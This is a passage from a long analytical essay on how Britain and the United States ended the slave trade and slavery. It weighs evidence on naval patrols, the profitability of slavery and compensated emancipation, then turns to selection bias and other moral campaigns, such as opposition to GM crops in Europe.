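Wilberforce answered in 1789 that the same reasoning would excuse any robbery or murder that somebody else was ready to commit. He also predicted that France was too enlightened to take up a trade that Britain had given up as wicked and ruinous. Pitt made a better reply in 1792. He argued that if every country waited for all the others to agree, none would ever stop, and that other countries could use Britain, the largest trader, as their excuse. Of these arguments, only Wilberforce's prediction depended on what France would do.

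By 1807 the war had weakened the objection that rivals would take over the trade. France had lost Saint-Domingue and been defeated at Trafalgar, so it could not have taken over much of the trade while the fighting lasted. The British navy could also capture enemy slave ships under the laws of war. Burroughs (2015), in *Suppression of the Atlantic slave trade*, adds that it seized American and Danish ships too, without legal authority, on the ground that their governments had also banned the trade. Parliament therefore banned the trade when rivals were unusually weak, and did not learn how they would respond until after the peace of 1815.

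### How the trade moved

British merchants soon stopped trading slaves openly. From 1811 a Briton caught slaving faced fourteen years' banishment to a penal colony, and in 1814 Parliament banned loans to foreign slave merchants. But some Britons kept trading under other flags, and British ports went on fitting out slave ships.

Spanish, Portuguese, Brazilian, French and American traders replaced the British. Burroughs reports that by the 1820s the Atlantic trade was nearly as large as in its peak decades, the 1780s and 1790s. Kaufmann and Pape put the average for 1811 to 1850 at 525,000 captives a decade, compared with 771,000 who reached the main American markets in the 1790s.

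These figures allow a rough estimate of displacement, the movement of a banned activity to rivals who have not banned it. In the 1790s British ships carried about half of all captives, roughly 385,000, and other countries' ships carried the rest. If those countries later carried 525,000 a decade, they added about 140,000, a little over a third of what Britain had given up. The estimate mixes counts of people landed with counts of people shipped, and it ignores the growing demand for sugar and coffee, which would have enlarged the trade anyway. It also averages decades when the trade was larger with decades when it was smaller. In the late 1840s traders were again shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the record.

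Rivals therefore took over much of the trade Britain gave up, but not all of it, and Kaufmann and Pape go too far when they write that the trade continued "almost unabated". The defenders of the trade were right that rivals would step in, though the main buyers were Brazil and Cuba rather than France.

### Treaties and patrols

Once the war ended, Britain had no right to stop foreign ships at sea. In 1817 the judge Sir William Scott ruled on the *Louis*, a French ship that a British warship had seized. As *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) recounts, he held that no government had the right to free Africa by trampling on the independence of other states. Britain therefore needed a treaty with each country whose flag a slave trader might fly.

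Most governments readily promised to end the trade. France did so in 1815, Spain and Portugal in 1817, and Brazil in 1826. Britain also wanted ways to enforce these promises. It sought a mutual right of search, which would let each country's warships inspect the other's merchant ships, and joint courts, with judges from both countries, to try captured ships. It also wanted the power to condemn ships that carried slaving equipment, such as shackles, but no captives, because otherwise a captain could wait offshore with an empty hold until the patrol had gone.

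Slave traders could avoid British searches by flying the flag of a country that had no search treaty with Britain. Captains carried several flags and sets of papers and used whichever suited the waters they were in. Many flew the American flag, because the United States refused to sign a mutual search treaty until 1862. Naval officers had to know which treaty applied to each ship, and an officer who seized a ship wrongly could have to compensate its owner himself.

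The navy kept a permanent squadron off West Africa from 1819 to 1870. According to Burroughs, it peaked in the middle and late 1840s at more than 36 ships and 4,000 men, and included about 15 per cent of the warships then in service. For most of the period it was much smaller, with fewer than ten ships before 1835. Its ships were often old and slow, and Lord Palmerston, foreign secretary for most of the 1830s, complained that the navy sent its worst tubs to chase fast American clippers.

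Between 1808 and 1867 the navy intercepted about 1,600 slave ships carrying some 160,000 people. That is less than 8 per cent of the roughly 2.1 million people traded between 1811 and 1850 alone. The naval historian Christopher Lloyd estimated that the patrols stopped about 10 per cent of the traffic. Burroughs thinks the risk of capture also raised costs enough to keep hundreds of thousands of others from being shipped. But contemporaries warned that this risk led traders to crowd more captives into each ship, making the crossing crueller.

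Abolitionists disagreed about what to do instead. The pacifists of the British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society opposed the use of force. In 1841 Buxton, who had led the campaign for emancipation in the Commons, got government support for an expedition up the Niger that aimed to replace slaving with farming and ordinary commerce. Fever killed many of the expedition's members, and its model farm failed.

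### Brazil and Cuba close their ports

Brazil passed a law against the slave trade in 1831 but did not enforce it. Demand for coffee and sugar was growing, and imports of captives grew with it. When Brazil let its search agreement with Britain lapse in 1845, Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act. *The aftermath of the Aberdeen Act* (2010) describes how the act directed British warships to seize Brazilian slave ships and British courts to try them. The British government insisted that this was legal because Brazil had agreed in 1826 that the trade was piracy.

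In June 1850 the British navy entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and exchanged fire with a coastal fort. In September Brazil passed a new law against the trade, and this time enforced it.

*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* disputes the popular account that British gunboats alone ended the slave trade to Brazil. If force had been enough, years of capturing slave ships should have ended the trade sooner. Brazil also needed a government able to enforce a ban against its own landowners and traders, and leaders who had concluded that they should. It had neither in 1831. On this account, British pressure helped Brazil's leaders decide when to act, and the Brazilian state stopped the landings.

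Cuba kept importing slaves the longest, partly because Britain feared that strong action there would lead the United States to seize the island. In 1858 the British navy began stopping suspected slave ships in Cuban waters, but it withdrew after angry American protests. The American flag stopped protecting slave ships in 1862, during the Civil War, when Lincoln's government agreed that the two navies could search each other's merchant ships for slaves. Cuba banned slave imports in 1867.

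### How much of this was Britain's doing?

Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the slave trade. *The long campaign*, a paper by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan summarised on Marginal Revolution, finds that the naval patrols were at best modestly effective and that Brazil's 1850 law had a much larger effect. The findings measure different things, since the first covers British efforts as a whole and the second separates the patrols from Brazil's law.

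Kaufmann and Pape seem to divide the trade by market and credit Britain with closing every market except the French and the American. Import figures for 1804 and 1805 produce nearly the same estimate, since the British colonies, Brazil and Spanish America took about 77 per cent of the captives who went to the four main markets. Kaufmann and Pape thus include Britain's own ban, which needed no patrols, and attribute Brazil's and Cuba's decisions entirely to British pressure.

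Gwee and Tan studied how many ships the navy sent and whether the trade then shrank. They found that the patrols had a modest effect, but Britain may still have played a large role, because the Aberdeen Act gave Brazil a reason to pass its 1850 law. If Brazilians deserve half the credit for that law, the share of the trade that Britain ended falls from about 80 per cent to about 65, using the 1804 and 1805 figures. That is still most of the trade, and the largest and most certain part of it ended because Britain closed its own ports.

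The two studies also differ on why Britain kept paying. Gwee and Tan found that ideology, meaning opposition to the slave trade on principle, best explained support for the patrols in parliamentary votes on ending them. Kaufmann and Pape emphasise elections. From 1835 to 1857 the two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart in the national vote, and Dissenters made up about a fifth of the electorate, so governments of either party found it safer to continue. In a lecture published by History Reclaimed, the naval historian Andrew Lambert describes the Liberals as split down the middle over the patrols, which suggests that party discipline did not decide the matter. Members could have shared the beliefs of the Dissenters who voted for them, so it is hard to tell from parliamentary votes whether they acted on principle or under electoral pressure.

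Institutions also helped sustain the campaign against the slave trade. The Foreign Office had a slave trade department from 1821, and some politicians came to think that abandoning the campaign would damage British prestige. Such arguments helped defeat an 1850 motion to withdraw the squadron.

### Where conviction gave way

The public was less willing to keep paying more for sugar. After emancipation, high duties on foreign sugar protected the sugar that freed workers grew in the British colonies. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that this cost British consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. Over eleven years that comes to about £58 million, enough to account for nearly all of the "dearer sugar" line in their table.

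Abolitionists had hoped that free labour would prove cheaper than slavery, but by the early 1840s the price of colonial sugar had shown that it was not. The movement's beliefs now conflicted. Free trade was popular among Dissenters, and cheap sugar would help the poor, but that sugar was grown by enslaved people in Cuba and Brazil. Voluntary Action History Society's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013) describes how antislavery opinion, once united, split after 1833 into many strands that reached quite different positions.

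The abolitionists still prevailed in 1841, when the Whig government proposed to remove the protective duties on sugar, timber and grain. The Conservative leader Sir Robert Peel took the abolitionists' side on sugar, and 33 Whig members deserted the government, which fell. But five years later Parliament voted to equalise the sugar duties. According to Kaufmann and Pape, this was the only time in the period when abolitionists faced a mass campaign against them.

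After Parliament voted to give up the sugar duties in 1846, sugar output and the demand for captives rose sharply in Brazil and Cuba. Kaufmann and Pape attribute most of the growth in slave exports in the late 1840s to that vote. British households were buying more of the sugar that captives were taken to grow at the same time as the British navy had its largest squadron off Africa. The duties had cost the public about twenty times as much each year as Eltis's minimum estimate of the cost of suppressing the slave trade, which Parliament chose to continue in 1850.

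Ministers also helped planters find cheap workers. The 1807 Act had allowed the government to enlist Africans freed from slave ships or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years. By Lester's count, the authorities forced at least 8,000 into the army and navy and allotted at least 75,000 to employers in Sierra Leone as farm labourers or servants. After emancipation, officials sent some 15,000 rescued people to the West Indies to replace the labour planters had lost. Burroughs doubts that their freedom there differed clearly from the bondage they would have faced if their captors had completed the voyage.

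India supplied far more workers. The first ships took Indian labourers to British Guiana in 1838, the year apprenticeship ended. The labourers signed indentures, contracts that bound them to one estate for a term of years and made leaving it a crime. They were paid, and their children were born free, so the system was not slavery. After abolitionists protested at the treatment of the first arrivals, the authorities stopped the traffic, but allowed it again in the mid-1840s as planters complained of ruin. Recruiters kept sending indentured Indians to the British Caribbean until 1917.

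## Was American slavery profitable, and what ended it?

Jamaica's enslaved population shrank after the ban on imported captives, but the American one kept growing. The southern states held about 654,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860, according to the economist Bourne's table of census counts. Yet in the early twentieth century the leading American historians of slavery taught that the system was already failing when the Civil War began.

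### The claim that slavery was dying

In 1905 the Georgia-born historian Ulrich Phillips found that the price of slaves had risen much faster than the price of cotton since 1815, and concluded that planters were paying more for workers than the workers could earn. He thought owners kept slavery going to control Black people, whom he considered naturally incompetent. Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, calls him a racist and an apologist for slavery whose economic evidence consisted of one series of prices.

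In 1929 Charles Ramsdell added the argument that slavery was running out of new land. Cotton planters had kept moving west to fresh soil, and by 1860 they were nearing the dry plains of Texas, where he thought cotton could not grow. He concluded that slavery had reached its "natural limits" and would have died out within a generation, probably sooner. He therefore saw the war as a needless tragedy, a conclusion that suited those who denied that the South had fought for slavery.

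Phillips's argument works only if each worker's output stayed the same. If the price of an enslaved field hand doubles while the price of cotton stays the same, the buyer is no worse off as long as the worker produces twice as much. Output per worker rose before the war, as planters adopted new cotton varieties and better gins, and transport became cheaper.

### Pricing a person as an investment

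The economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer tested Phillips's claim in a 1958 paper. They treated buying an enslaved person like buying a machine or a bond, and asked what yearly return a buyer could expect at late-1840s prices.

Their typical case was a prime field hand, a young man fit for full work, on average cotton land:

- The man cost $925, and the land and equipment he needed cost another $450, so the owner invested $1,375.
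- He grew 3.75 bales of cotton a year. At 400 pounds a bale and 8 cents a pound, the crop sold for $120.
- His food, clothing, medical care and share of the overseer's wages cost about $20.50, which left the owner $99.50.
- Conrad and Meyer assumed that he would work for 30 years.

The rate of return is the interest rate at which 30 yearly payments of $99.50 are worth $1,375 at the start, which is about 6 per cent in this simplified calculation. Conrad and Meyer's own results were 4.5 to 6.5 per cent for average land, about 8 per cent for somewhat better land and more than 10 per cent for the rich soil beside the Mississippi.

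An enslaved woman picked less cotton than a man, but her children belonged to her owner, who could sell them or put them to work. Conrad and Meyer put the return on women at 7 to 8 per cent. Other investments paid about 6 to 8 per cent, so owning people was about as profitable as the alternatives. Phillips missed this income because he insisted that planters did not raise slaves for sale.

Owners on the worn-out land of the Upper South relied on such sales. In the 1850s, more than a tenth of the enslaved people in exporting states such as Virginia and Kentucky were moved to other states. Most studies find that traders handled at least half of these moves. Sutch calculates that an enslaved teenager in Maryland in 1850 had a 12 to 16 per cent chance of being sold to a trader within ten years.

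### How well the result has held up

Critics challenged Conrad and Meyer's assumptions. Noel Butlin argued that they had counted too many surviving children per woman, and his corrections lowered the return on enslaved women to about 4.5 per cent. The economist Douglass North thought that plantations bought much of their food from the West, whereas Conrad and Meyer had allowed only $7 to $10 a year for bought food and clothing. Buying all of it would have cost $25 to $40, which would lower the return in the example from 6 per cent to less than 4 if the crop stayed the same.

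Robert Gallman compared the grain grown on a sample of 5,229 farms from the 1860 census with the amount their people and animals needed. Farms with 50 or more acres of improved land usually had a surplus. Planters had to feed their enslaved workers all year, so they had them grow corn in the months when cotton needed little work. The low allowance for bought food was therefore reasonable.

*The Economics of American Negro Slavery* (Evans 1962) avoided most of these problems by using about 6,600 rents paid for enslaved workers. Owners often hired out enslaved people by the year, and the hirer usually paid for food, clothing and shelter, so the rent was roughly what a worker earned for the owner. James Foust and Dale Swan, and Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, used the census sample instead.

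| Estimate | Period | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Conrad and Meyer, men | 1846–50 | 4.5–6.5% |
| Conrad and Meyer, women | 1846–50 | 7.1–8.1% |
| Evans | 1846–50 | 12.6–17.0% |
| Evans | 1856–60 | 9.5–10.3% |
| Foust and Swan | 1849 | 9.3% |
| Foust and Swan | 1859 | 6.9% |
| Fogel and Engerman | 1860 | 10% |

Estimates based on rents for hired slaves are probably too high. Many of the rents came from a few city firms, where workers died younger than on farms. Owners also paid agents' fees and lost income between hirings. Sutch, who estimated a return of about 6 per cent in 1965, now puts the average for the whole South between 6 and 8 per cent. The economist Edward Saraydar found returns close to zero, but other researchers rejected his method.

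A buyer could reasonably expect these returns, but anyone who bought a young worker in the 1850s had lost the whole investment by 1865.

### Did buyers expect slavery to last?

Slave prices reflect what buyers expected. By Evans's figures, the average price in the Lower South rose from $926 in the late 1840s to $1,658 in the late 1850s, while the yearly rent rose only from $168 to $196.50. The price of a person therefore rose from five and a half years' rent to almost eight and a half. Buyers must have expected rents to keep rising or been content with a lower return, and neither is likely if they feared that slavery would soon end. By then, abolitionists had been campaigning for a generation, and an antislavery party was contesting elections across the North.

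Slavery would have become uneconomic only if a worker's output no longer covered his keep and the cost of raising him, so high returns alone do not show that it could last. If cotton had become unprofitable at existing slave prices, those prices would have fallen until buyers could earn a normal return again. Existing owners would have lost money, but the system would have continued. In the late 1850s, an enslaved worker hired out in the Lower South earned his owner nearly $200 a year above his keep, so slavery was far from becoming uneconomic.

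Ramsdell's objection that slavery was running out of land is weak for the same reason. Planters grew cotton on millions of acres of Texas after the war, and owners also used enslaved people in mines and ironworks and on railways.

Gavin Wright, an economic historian, made a better argument that slavery was headed for economic trouble. The boom of the 1850s depended on British demand for cotton, which had grown quickly for decades and slowed sharply after 1860. The war disrupted supply but did not cause most of the slowdown in demand. If he is right, slave prices would probably have fallen in the 1860s even without a war. The crash would have hurt owners, but it would not necessarily have led them to free anyone, just as falling cotton prices in the 1840s had not.

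### The fight over *Time on the Cross*

In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Fogel and Engerman argued that slavery was efficient as well as profitable. They estimated that southern slave farms were 28 per cent more efficient than free southern farms, and that southern farming as a whole was 35 per cent more efficient than northern farming. They credited good management and diligent workers, whom they said owners motivated more with rewards than with the whip.

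Other economic historians tried to reproduce the results and mostly failed. Sutch was one of the critics, so his account is not neutral, but two of their objections are easy to check. Northern farms grew no cotton, so Fogel and Engerman compared the money value of each region's crops, which measures how well a crop sold, not how well people worked. They also used data from 1859, when the cotton harvest was unusually large and the price hardly fell. Wright found that slave farms had no advantage over other farms growing the same mix of crops.

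Fogel and Engerman later gave up the claim about the quality and diligence of the workers but kept defending the efficiency figures. The dispute did not weaken the finding that slavery was profitable for slaveholders. If anything, a high value of crops per worker supports it.

### Was slavery central to American growth?

Bourne puts the market value of the enslaved population just before the Civil War at between $3.1 billion and $3.6 billion. Williamson reaches a similar figure by multiplying nearly 4 million people by an average value of about $800. National output in 1860 was about $4.1 billion, judging from calculations reported by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, so slave wealth equaled between three-quarters and nearly nine-tenths of a year's output. The people whom Britain freed in the 1830s had been worth only about an eighth of British national income.

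Historians disagree about how much slavery contributed to growth, which the size of this wealth does not show. Scholars in the New History of Capitalism argue that slavery built the modern American economy. In *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), Edward Baptist argued that planters raised output by torture. In his account, overseers set each picker a daily quota, whipped those who fell short and then raised the quota. Baptist also estimated that cotton accounted for almost half of American economic activity in 1836.

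Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, economists who had collected records of how much cotton enslaved people picked, disputed both claims. The amount a worker picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1800 and 1860. They did not deny the whippings, but they attributed most of the increase to new varieties of cotton with bolls that were easier to pick. Violence could explain the increase only if it had become steadily more effective for 60 years.

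Olmstead and Rhode also object that Baptist's total counts some of the same money twice. He started with a cotton crop worth about 5 per cent of national output, then added what planters spent on land, slaves and supplies and what other businesses earned from handling cotton. If a planter sells $100 of cotton and spends $40 of that on food for his workers, counting both sums gives $140, even though the $100 already includes the $40. They are right, and the estimate of half the economy should be discarded. Cotton was still the country's largest export, so slavery mattered more to foreign trade than to total output.

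Average income in the South, counting the enslaved, grew by 1.45 per cent a year between 1840 and 1860, compared with 1.30 per cent in the North. But it grew by less than 1.3 per cent in each of the South's three regions. The overall rate was higher because planters kept moving people from poor soil in the east to rich soil in the west. In 1860, average income was still only $96 in the South, compared with $141 in the North.

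Southern manufacturers earned two to three times the return of southern farmers, yet only 6 per cent of planters invested in manufacturing. Wright and Sutch suggest that people save to reach a certain level of wealth, and that planters who reached it by owning people saw less need to build factories. When emancipation wiped out the wealth planters held in slaves, the American savings rate rose sharply.

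National accounts also leave out the losses of the enslaved, which researchers whose work Chicago Booth describes have tried to include. They valued the freedom each enslaved person lost at $420 a year, subtracted the $60 a year that each person's enslavement added to output, and multiplied the difference by 4 million people. The result, about 35 per cent of output, is their highest estimate of what the economy gained from emancipation, and their lowest is about 4 per cent. The range is wide because nobody can observe what an enslaved person would have paid to be free. Even on the lowest estimate, slavery left the country worse off, although it could make its owners rich.

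Historians now broadly agree that slaveholders earned normal or better returns and that the prices of enslaved people rose until the war. They disagree about how efficient the plantations were and how much of the country's growth depended on them. The political question depends on the points of agreement, because slaveholders had $3 billion or more to lose from abolition.

### Emancipation where there was little to lose

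The northern states that abolished slavery had few people to free. Census counts show about 40,000 enslaved people in New England, New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 1790, and about 27,000 in 1810, by which time all of those states had acted against slavery. Over the same period the enslaved population of the South grew by 450,000, eleven times the North's 1790 total. Gradual abolition laws, which left most of the cost with the enslaved, were enough to end slavery over several decades where it was small, but no state where slavery was central passed one.

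After Nat Turner's revolt in 1831, Virginia's legislature debated ending slavery, and some slaveholders worried that keeping it was too dangerous. The economist Thomas Roderick Dew then published an influential defence of slavery, arguing that sudden abolition would ruin the southern economy and that slavery also benefited the enslaved. An essay published by Gale, a reference publisher, describes his defence as the basis of proslavery arguments for decades. Before Dew's defence, most of slavery's supporters had called it a necessary evil.

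Many owners freed enslaved people in the years after the American Revolution. By 1860, according to Bourne, most southern states had banned owners from doing so within the state or by will.

### A hated minority

Free Black Americans had opposed slavery longest and most consistently. David Walker, a free Black man in Boston, published an *Appeal* in 1829 that urged the enslaved to resist. Copies reached Savannah, and Georgia then made it a capital crime to circulate writings meant to stir up revolt. William Lloyd Garrison, a white Bostonian, founded *The Liberator* in 1831 and called for immediate emancipation.

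Garrison's movement never had nearly as much support as abolitionists had in Britain. The American Anti-Slavery Society claimed about 250,000 members in 1838, when the free states had more than 9 million people. Most white northerners blamed abolitionists for stirring up trouble with the South. A Boston mob led Garrison through the streets at the end of a rope, and in 1837 a mob in Illinois murdered Elijah Lovejoy, the editor of an antislavery newspaper.

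Petitions had worked in Britain, but from 1836 the U.S. House of Representatives used a "gag rule" to set aside antislavery petitions without reading or debating them. John Quincy Adams, a former president then serving in the House, led the fight against the rule and defeated it in 1844. By then he had turned the issue into one of free speech, which mattered to many northerners who cared little about slavery.

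The movement also split bitterly over tactics. Garrison rejected the Constitution as a proslavery document, wanted the free states to leave the Union, and relied on moral persuasion. He also let women and Black people speak at meetings, which offended many white men in the movement. The New York merchants Arthur and Lewis Tappan wanted to elect antislavery men to office, which was the only one of the two approaches that could produce votes in Congress.

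### Antislavery as a limit on expansion

Antislavery parties won more votes after they narrowed their demands. The Liberty Party, which abolitionists founded, won about 2 per cent of the presidential vote in 1844. The Free Soil Party, which dropped abolition and demanded only that Congress keep slavery out of the western territories, won 10 per cent in 1848. The Republicans took up the same demand after the Kansas–Nebraska Act of 1854 opened new territory to slavery, and won 33 per cent in 1856. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 with just under 40 per cent of the vote and no electoral votes from slave states.

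People wanted to keep slavery out of the West for very different reasons. Some hoped this would gradually end slavery. Others wanted the land for white farmers and did not want to live near Black people, enslaved or free. Free-labour ideology united the two groups because it held that slavery degraded white workers as well as Black ones. Lincoln hated slavery but was not an abolitionist, and he favoured voluntary colonisation, the settlement of freed people outside the United States.

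Slaveholders had reasons to fear a limit on slavery's expansion, even though the Republicans promised to leave slavery alone where it existed. Immigrants settled mostly in the North, where the jobs were, so the free states were gaining seats in the House. New slave states would have kept the balance in the Senate. Ransom argues in *Causes, Costs and Consequences* that economic factors played a large part in causing the war, and describes Charles and Mary Beard's older view that the war was a "Second American Revolution" that gave power to industry. The Beards' view underrates slavery itself as an economic interest.

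Wright has suggested that owners were protecting the price of their slaves more than that year's crop. Fear of a hostile government could by itself have lowered slave prices by a tenth, which would have cost owners about $320 million.

Seven states had seceded by February 1861, before Lincoln took office. Mississippi declared that its position was tied to slavery, "the greatest material interest of the world". In March Congress approved an amendment that would have barred the federal government from ever interfering with slavery in the states, and Lincoln said he did not object. None of the seven states returned to the Union, and four more seceded after fighting began in April.

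### War and flight

Lincoln went to war to restore the Union, and at first he promised not to touch slavery. Enslaved people made that promise hard to keep by escaping to Union lines. In May 1861 three men whom the Confederate army had put to work on its defences escaped to Fort Monroe in Virginia. The Union commander, Benjamin Butler, refused to return them, arguing that they were property the enemy was using for war. Many more followed, and in August Congress allowed the army to seize slaves who were working for the Confederate forces.

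In July 1862 Congress went further and declared that the slaves of rebels were free once they reached Union lines. The Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863 extended this to all enslaved people in rebel areas and opened the army to Black men. About 180,000 served, most of them formerly enslaved. Several hundred thousand people escaped to Union lines during the war, which took labour from the Confederacy and gave some of it to the Union.

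Freedom still depended on where the armies went. Most of the 4 million remained enslaved until the Confederacy collapsed in 1865.

### What would it have cost to buy freedom?

Britain had paid its slaveholders, and Lincoln hoped the United States could do the same. He began with Delaware, which had stayed in the Union. In 1860, 587 owners there held 1,798 enslaved people, who made up 1.6 per cent of the population. Delaware's owners should have been the most likely to sell.

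In late 1861, Lincoln drafted a plan to end slavery in Delaware. The federal government would give the state $719,200 in bonds, or $400 for each enslaved person, in instalments over 31 years. Under one version, some people would have remained enslaved until 1893. Supporters canvassed the state legislature early in 1862, found that they would lose, and never introduced the bill.

The price can't have been the main obstacle. The offer of $400 for each enslaved person was about half the national average value, but enslaved people in Delaware were probably valued below that average because state law restricted selling them elsewhere. An average owner would have received about $1,200. Opponents objected to federal interference rather than the price, and warned that emancipation would lead to racial equality, though the state already had almost 20,000 free Black residents. Slavery had little economic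 value left in Delaware, but the legislature refused to end it.

Lincoln tried again with the other loyal slave states. In March 1862 he told a senator that less than half a day's spending on the war would buy every slave in Delaware at that price, and that 87 days' spending would cover the other border states and Washington as well. In July most of the border-state congressmen turned him down. In April Congress had freed about 3,000 people in Washington, D.C., where it needed no state's consent, and paid the owners an average of up to $300 per person.

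The Civil War cost about two and a half times as much as buying the freedom of every slave at the market price in 1860 would have, and it killed around 700,000 people. Goldin (1973), in *The Economics of Emancipation*, estimated that full compensation to slaveholders would have cost about $2.7 billion. A gradual plan would have cost taxpayers less. Goldin and Lewis (1975), in *The Economic Cost of the American Civil War*, put the direct cost of the war at about $6.7 billion, counting both governments' spending, the property destroyed and the economic value of the men killed and wounded.

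Nobody faced that choice in 1860, because nobody knew what the war would cost. The bill for compensation would also have been far larger than any Americans had paid. Borrowing $2.7 billion at 6 per cent would have cost $162 million a year in interest alone, almost three times the federal government's annual revenue of about $56 million. Compensation had been a much lighter burden for Britain.

Even if Congress had been willing to raise taxes that much, slaveholders would have had to agree to sell. They had left the Union over a limit on slavery in new territory and ignored an offer to protect slavery permanently. The comparison of costs therefore shows how much the war wasted, but not that a peaceful purchase was possible.

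### Who ended it?

Historians who credit mobilization with ending slavery begin their accounts long before the war. Sinha, in *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism*, argues that Black and white abolitionists made one movement and that the resistance of the enslaved shaped it from the beginning. She faults David Brion Davis for leaving out Black writers such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, and for understating the importance of slave revolts to abolition. The flight to Fort Monroe fits her account well, because thousands of people had already run away before 1861 and northerners had fought the federal law that required their return.

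In *Freedom National* (2013), James Oakes credits the Republican Party with ending slavery. He argues that Republicans meant to destroy it from the start, first by surrounding it with free territory and then, once the South rebelled, by military emancipation. On this view, the laws of 1861 and 1862 carried out a plan that Republicans had discussed for years. Eric Foner's *The Fiery Trial* (2010) gives more weight to how Lincoln's views changed. In Foner's account, Lincoln first supported gradual, compensated emancipation and colonisation, then gave them up under pressure from abolitionists, Republicans in Congress and enslaved people.

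Gary Gallagher argues in *The Union War* (2011) that the war was the main cause of slavery's end. Most northern soldiers fought to save the Union, and they accepted emancipation because it would help them win. If the Union had won in 1861 or early 1862, slavery would probably have survived.

Gallagher is most convincing on why emancipation came when it did. But without the antislavery vote, there would have been no Republican president to prompt the South to secede, and a different president might not have made emancipation a war aim. Oakes is right that Republicans had the legal arguments ready, but they had no lawful way to end slavery in the states while those states remained in the Union and at peace.

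Secession mattered because the slave states could otherwise have blocked the Thirteenth Amendment. An amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so the fifteen slave states of 1860 could together have blocked one until the Union had 60 states, ten more than it has today. An amendment also needs two-thirds of the House, which the Thirteenth Amendment only just reached in 1865. The Confederate states would have had about 58 seats, and if their members had been there to vote no, support would have fallen to about 51 per cent.

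Britain's slaveholders were too few in the Commons to stop emancipation, but American slaveholders had a veto until they gave it up by seceding. Abolitionists deserve credit for making slavery an issue a party could win elections on, and for ensuring that some of those in power would use the war to attack it. Secession made abolition possible within five years rather than much later.

Maryland and Missouri abolished slavery during the war. Kentucky and Delaware, which had refused Lincoln's offer of federal money for emancipation, still had it when the Thirteenth Amendment took effect in December 1865. Slaveholders there received nothing, and in 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment barred the federal government and the states from paying for the loss of a slave.

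## Have other moral campaigns stopped lucrative businesses?

Britain and the United States both ended slavery while many owners were still profiting from it, and historians study the two campaigns closely because they succeeded. Far fewer people study campaigns that petitioned for years and failed. Anyone who learns about moral campaigns mainly from abolition will probably overestimate how often they succeed.

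### Why a famous success misleads

Political scientists call this problem selection bias. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, illustrates it with research on economic growth. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries grew quickly had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled trade unions, so the scholars concluded that weak unions helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from one to four on how harshly they repressed labour, and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Harsher repression went with faster growth within East Asia, but there was no such link across developing countries as a whole, because many repressive governments ruled slow-growing economies.

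British abolitionists had petitions, a boycott, sympathetic congregations and pledges from candidates. These explain their victory only if campaigns that lacked them tended to lose. American abolitionists also had petitions and congregations, but for eight years the House of Representatives set their petitions aside unread.

Nobody has a full list of moral campaigns against lucrative businesses, so the real success rate is unknown. Published histories could overstate it if historians write more often about victories than defeats. For example, if campaigners attacked 40 lucrative trades and defeated four, and historians wrote a book about each victory but about only two of the 36 defeats, a reader of those six books would think that campaigns win two times in three, when they actually win one time in ten.

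Kaufmann and Pape chose the British campaign because it was the most expensive they could find, so it can help build a theory but can't be used to estimate how likely such campaigns are to succeed. They count a policy as costly moral action abroad only if the government defended it on moral grounds, it left the country's citizens worse off on balance, and many of them knew it. Only the British campaign clearly qualifies, even if they overestimated its cost. They suggest other cases to study, including American and French emancipation, British and Dutch efforts to stop the burning of widows in Asia, and Norway's foreign aid. They also recommend studying cases in which governments considered acting but did nothing, such as the Allies' failure to bomb Auschwitz.

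### Four campaigns side by side

The campaigns in the table are also famous, so they cannot remove the bias. But one of them won and later lost, and another has not won.

| Target | Money at stake | Who pushed | What stopped | Did it last? | Did others take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Worldwide seed sales of $2.3 billion in 1999 | Environmental and consumer groups, some farmers, Green parties | Nearly all planting in the European Union | Yes, since about 1999 | Yes, mainly the Americas |
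| Alcohol in the United States | One of the country's largest industries | Protestant churches, women's groups, the Anti-Saloon League | Legal manufacture and sale, from 1920 | No, repealed in 1933 | Yes, smugglers and illegal producers |
| Indian opium sold to China | Once about a seventh of the Indian government's revenue | Missionaries, Quakers, Chinese reformers | Exports from India to China, by 1913 | Yes | Yes, mainly Chinese growers |
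| Fossil fuels | Trillions of dollars in reserves | Climate campaigners | Some pipelines, and coal power in a few countries | Varies | Yes, in most cases |

### Genetically modified crops

A genetically modified (GM) crop carries genes that scientists have inserted, for example to make maize poisonous to insects. Farmers began planting GM crops widely in 1996, and worldwide seed sales rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. The American company Monsanto was among the largest sellers.

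European opinion turned against the crops in the same years. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) reports surveys in which opposition rose from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 46 to 65 per cent in France between 1996 and 1999, though only from 22 to 25 per cent in the Netherlands. No GM food had caused a health disaster, but in March 1996 the British government had admitted that people were probably catching a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"), after years of saying that beef was safe. O'Brien argues that this made people doubt what officials said about GM food.

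National governments acted early, though cautiously. In November 1997 a new French coalition that included the Greens allowed farmers to grow GM maize but suspended GM rapeseed and beet (Kuntz, 2014, *GMO case in France*). Campaigners were also putting pressure on shops. In 1998 Iceland Foods, a British supermarket chain, announced it would stop using GM ingredients in its own brands, and nearly every large European supermarket and food manufacturer followed. Mohorčich attributes this to the structure of the trade. Food processors depend on supermarkets, grain dealers depend on processors, and farmers depend on dealers, so pressure on supermarkets reached farmers. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals, which was enough to stop the European Union (EU) from granting any.

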